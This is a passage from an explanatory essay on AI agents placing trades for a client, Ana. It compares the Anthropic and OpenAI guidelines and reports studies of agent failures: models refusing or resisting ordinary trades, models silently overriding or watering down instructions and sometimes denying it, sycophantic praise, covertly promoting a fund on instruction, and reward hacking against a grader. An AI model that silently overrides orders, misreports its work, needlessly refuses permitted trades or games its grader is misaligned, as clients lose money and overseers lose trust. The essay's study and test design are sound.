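When a broker builds an agent on one of these models, the model receives instructions from both the broker and the customer. Anthropic calls a business that builds on Claude an operator, and wants Claude to respect the operator's right to make reasonable product decisions without explaining them. A broker could therefore tell Claude not to discuss cryptocurrency or to sell no more than $34,000 of shares a day.

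Anthropic lets operators limit or adjust Claude's help, but not turn Claude against the people using it. Anthropic also tells Claude that it should basically never lie to or actively deceive anyone it deals with, and that it should make clear when it declines part of a task, though it need not say why. If the broker's daily limit stops Ana's sale, the agent should at least tell her that it hasn't sold everything, so that she can phone the broker or go elsewhere.

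OpenAI has a similar hierarchy. The company sets the outer boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the developer's limits. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an earlier version of the spec, says developers and users can fully customise the model's behaviour within the platform's rules. It also says OpenAI wants models to avoid "steering users with an agenda".

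The new Spec also tells models not to get around a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly. An agent that reaches its selling limit should therefore tell Ana and not look for another way to sell.

Some broker instructions are easy to judge by these standards. A broker that tells the model to offer only the broker's own funds has narrowed its service, much as a shop does when it stocks only one brand. Telling the model to claim that no better interest rate exists is an instruction to lie. An instruction such as "when a client wants to sell, begin with the benefits of staying invested" is harder to judge. Everything the model says could be true, and a broker could call the order of topics a product decision. But the instruction would help a firm that charges a percentage of assets to keep its fee.

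### Where the documents leave Ana's order open

Neither company has published a rule for clients who sell in a crash. The table shows how their general guidance would probably apply.

| Situation | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| "Everything" might not include her bonds. | Ask, because the order is genuinely ambiguous. | Ask her to clarify. |
| She believes a false report about her fund company. | Tell her the truth, then respect her decision. | Give her the facts she lacks, then let her decide. |
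| She knows the facts but is frightened. | Voice any concern, then sell. | Point out consequences she may have overlooked, then sell. |
| She once wrote, "If shares fall, keep me invested." | Open. The letter may record her final goal, but today's order is a decision about her own life. | Remind her of the letter, but probably follow the new order. |
| A caller has told her to move the money to a "safe account". | Probably refuse, because the loss could be severe and irreversible. | Stop and check, because she would probably not endorse the transfer on reflection. |

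OpenAI's guidance is a little more specific about cases like Ana's letter. The new Spec explains how models should use memories and earlier conversations, and Mowshowitz reads it as telling them to adjust to a user's history without overriding the details of her request. The ban on acting on predictions is less help, because an agent that followed the letter would be acting on a decision Ana had made, not guessing what she might decide, even though she has since made another decision.

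Anthropic's warning about severe or irreversible harm also needs interpretation. Ana can buy her shares back after a sale, but perhaps only at a higher price and after paying tax. If Claude counted that as severe harm, it could refuse almost any large trade by a nervous client. The constitution's respect for personal decisions weighs against such refusals. The warning makes more sense for the transfer to a stranger, where she could lose all $340,000.

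Neither company says how likely regret must be before an agent should ask a question. Under the Spec, models should check with a person when they expect that she might not endorse her request on reflection. Anthropic wants fewer needless questions on simple tasks, but selling a whole retirement account isn't a simple task. A firm that uses either company's model for trading will have to set its own threshold.

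The Spec does cover what the agent should tell Ana about the sale's other effects, such as the tax. OpenAI has made its guidance on controlling and communicating side effects a default that users can override, so Ana could tell the agent to skip the tax estimate.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the Spec's added examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. That criticism seems fair for the angry email example. Most people know that the urge to send one usually passes by morning, and a day's delay rarely does any harm. Ana's order is harder because nobody knows whether she will regret selling, and waiting could cost her money.

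### Can a model recognise a fiduciary's duty?

A firm could tell its agent to act as Ana's fiduciary instead of trying to anticipate every case. Nay (2023) argued for this approach in *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*. A legal standard such as loyalty has a long history of examples, so it can guide an agent in situations that its instructions don't mention.

Nay imagines a client who tells an AI agent managing her investments to "optimize my wealth for retirement". The agent maximises her expected wealth, the average over all possible outcomes, and takes enormous risks. Suppose it could give her either $400,000 for certain or an even chance of $1 million or nothing. The agent would take the gamble because its average is higher, at $500,000, even though she would end up with nothing half the time.

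In Nay's story, the designers then tell the agent to maximise the chance that she reaches a minimum comfortable amount. She grows rich on paper, but her investments are so hard to sell that their price collapses when she needs money to live on and tries to sell them. The new goal is also flawed because missing the target by $1,000 counts the same as losing everything. If Ana needed $380,000 and her cash would certainly fall $12,000 short, the agent would choose a bet with a 60% chance of reaching the target and a 40% chance of ruining her.

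Nay tested whether models could understand the legal standard by turning American court opinions into thousands of questions about fiduciary duties. A model from OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper answered 27% of them correctly, worse than guessing. OpenAI's newest model at the start of 2023 scored 78%, and its predecessor scored 73%.

The rapid improvement supported Nay's prediction that more capable models would understand legal standards better. Today's models are far more capable, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Nay also tested whether models could recognize the standard, which doesn't show that they would follow it, since a dishonest adviser could probably pass an exam on fiduciary law. Researchers have since begun to test how models act on the instructions they receive, which is closer to what Ana needs to know.

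A simple test for financial advice would give a model two clients who differ only in when they need their money, one next year and the other in thirty years. If the model puts 60% in shares for both, it has ignored their circumstances, even if it can define the duty of care well.

### Refusing to trade

On Robinhood's earnings call in July 2026, the analyst Devin Ryan asked what the company was learning from customers who had connected AI agents to their accounts, and how those customers' investments had performed. Robinhood's chief executive, Vlad Tenev, replied that more than 100,000 people had opened accounts for agents, usually with a relatively small amount of money, but he gave no figure for their returns (*Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026).

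Tenev then described two problems for customers. They needed some technical skill to connect tools such as Codex or Claude Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic make mainly for programmers. The models were also often unfamiliar with trading, so "sometimes they'll fight you" and customers had to work hard to get them to cooperate. He said Robinhood was working on both.

He did not mention any particular kind of order. The model's reply in his example, "I don't really want to trade", suggests reluctance to trade at all. The remark is therefore poor evidence that models were protecting customers from bad decisions. It is also an anecdote from the head of a company that earns money when customers trade, and he gave no figures for how often models refused and did not say which ones did.

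A firm could test whether an agent is cautious or simply reluctant by giving it 100 reckless orders and 100 sensible ones. If the agent objected to 30 of each, customers could learn nothing about an order from its objection. If it objected to 30 reckless orders and only three sensible ones, customers would have reason to listen. Training the agent never to object would then eliminate three needless objections, but also 30 useful warnings.

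### Changing an order without saying so

An agent can also depart from an instruction without refusing it. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested how often models do this when a business user gives them a clear and lawful task, such as drafting payment terms the user has already negotiated. The model could write what the user asked for, or suggest changes separately from the main draft. If the model weakened or altered the instructions without flagging the change, AlShikh counted it as a silent override.

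The test gave 145 tasks from 12 areas of business to each of 15 models, for a total of 2,175 runs.

| Model | Tasks with a silent override |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 42.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 29.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 13.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 12.4% |
| The other 11 models combined | About 4.5% |

The gap was especially wide in finance and wealth management, where the two Claude models silently overrode 65.4% of instructions and the other 13 models overrode 6.5%. The true rate for Claude could be quite different, because areas averaged about 12 tasks each and the figure probably rests on only about two dozen answers. Across all areas, the difference between Claude and the other models is much too large to be chance.

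Anthropic tells Claude to avoid this. The faults listed in its constitution include giving someone a watered-down version of a task without telling her why, and Claude is supposed to say where it is not fully helping. Anthropic's emphasis on judgement might encourage such changes, but AlShikh's comparison cannot show this, because the companies' models differ in many other ways.

AlShikh also challenged Claude about 65 of the overrides, in four-turn exchanges. In about three-quarters of them, the model admitted that it had substituted its own judgement. In a fifth, it deflected the question, denied making the change or kept its caveats. The admissions are weaker evidence than the altered drafts, because a model may confess simply to agree with someone who keeps accusing it.

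Drafting a document differs from placing a trade, and a careful user can read a draft before sending it. But the same habit in a trading agent could do Ana more harm than an open refusal. Suppose she needs $300,000 for her sister's half of the house and tells the agent to sell all her shares, but it quietly keeps half of them and reports that it has dealt with her order. She would have $250,000 in cash and might not find out she was $50,000 short until the money was due. If the agent had refused, she could have placed the order herself that day.

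A broker can guard against this more easily than against bad advice. A separate program could compare Ana's order with the trades the agent placed and alert her to any difference. It would work well for "sell everything" but badly for "make my portfolio a bit safer", which doesn't specify exact trades.

### Giving way too easily

Models can also flatter users or endorse what they say instead of answering honestly, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. A sycophantic agent might praise Ana's decision to sell on Monday and then her decision to buy back on Tuesday.

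*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Harari, 2026) examined a career-planning agent built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In an earlier randomised trial, people who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans and more doubtful than people who completed the same programme as a written survey.

Harari's study coded all 17,930 turns of conversation, checked the coding against human coders, and compared what the agent did with what its designers had told it to do. The agent followed rules that were easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. Its designers had also told it not to flatter people and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them.

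Harari linked the worse outcome to the agent's repeated questions, not to its praise. The survey asked for each decision once, while the agent asked again when people hesitated, and those it pressed most ended up the most doubtful. They may have hesitated because they already had doubts, so this part of the study does not prove that the pressing caused their doubts. Randomisation does support the broader finding that people became less sure of their plans with the agent than with the survey.

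Money may affect people differently from careers, and newer models may behave better. Still, the study gives a firm reason for agents to be careful about asking "Are you sure?". Ana could answer that question four times without learning anything, then give in because she was tired of it. If the agent asked her once when she would need the money, she could mention the house.

Harari recommends writing instructions that someone can check. "Challenge the client gently" is hard to audit because the conversation doesn't show where a challenge was missing. A broker could instead write, "Before selling more than $50,000 of shares, state the estimated tax and ask when the client needs the money," then search its records for large sales where the agent skipped either step. An agent might still ask the question and ignore the answer, so someone would also have to read a sample of the conversations.

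An agreeable chatbot can do harm even when it doesn't praise the user. In the study by Ross and colleagues described earlier, some people became more confident in a financial misconception after a chatbot discussed it without correcting it.

A firm could test an agent for sycophancy by describing the same bad plan to it twice, once as the customer's idea and once as a stranger's. The plan might be to put all of one's retirement savings into a single company. If the agent calls the plan "reckless" when it comes from the stranger but "bold" when it comes from the customer, it is judging the plan by who suggested it.

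### Serving somebody else

A model that neither flatters customers nor refuses their orders could still serve someone else's interests. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Akbulut and colleagues, in which the researchers told Gemini 3 Pro to secretly promote one of two funds, and it did. The experiment shows that a firm could use a model against its customers, but not that models favour a broker's products without such instructions.

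In reinforcement learning, a grader, often another AI model, scores a model's answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers hope the model will learn to do what they and its users want, but it might instead learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will score highly.

Nay gives the example of a robot hand that researchers trained to grasp a ball. A human scored it by watching through a camera, and the hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it only appeared to grasp it.

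This matters for loyalty because a grader's preferences usually match a client's interests, so ordinary tests cannot show which a model is following. If a grader rewards financial advice that sounds prudent, a model that has learned to score well might urge Ana to stay invested because that is the standard advice, even after she has explained about the house. Her broker would gain nothing from this, so an examiner looking only for payments or commissions would find no conflict of interest.

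A robot hand is far simpler than a language model, so the example does not show that the models customers use today behave this way. Researchers could test for this behavior by teaching a model that its grader and its users want different things, then observing whose wishes it follows. In a financial version, the model might be taught that its grader prefers clients to stay invested, then be given a client with a good reason to sell.

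### What happens with real money?

There is much less evidence from real accounts. AlShikh's models wrote business documents, the people in Harari's study talked about careers, and those in Akbulut and colleagues' experiment divided mostly imaginary money. Tenev's remark about Robinhood's customers is at least some evidence on refusals, but there is no comparable public evidence on how often agents in real brokerage accounts go along with bad plans, quietly change orders or favour the broker.

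Robinhood could begin to fill this gap by collecting, with customers' permission, the instructions given to agents in its own app and the trades those agents make, then publishing how often the two differ. It may not see what customers type into an outside chatbot. Its customers have 150,000 accounts for outside agents. If each account received one instruction and the agents mishandled one in 1,000, 150 accounts would be affected.

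Measuring whether agents defer to customers too readily would take longer, because a customer may later regret a trade that exactly matches the order. The company could randomly choose half of the customers who order an unusually large sale and have the agent ask them one question before it sells. A month later, the company could ask both groups whether they would make the same decision again. Comparing their answers would show whether the question had helped customers do what they wanted, whereas their returns over that month would mostly reflect market movements.
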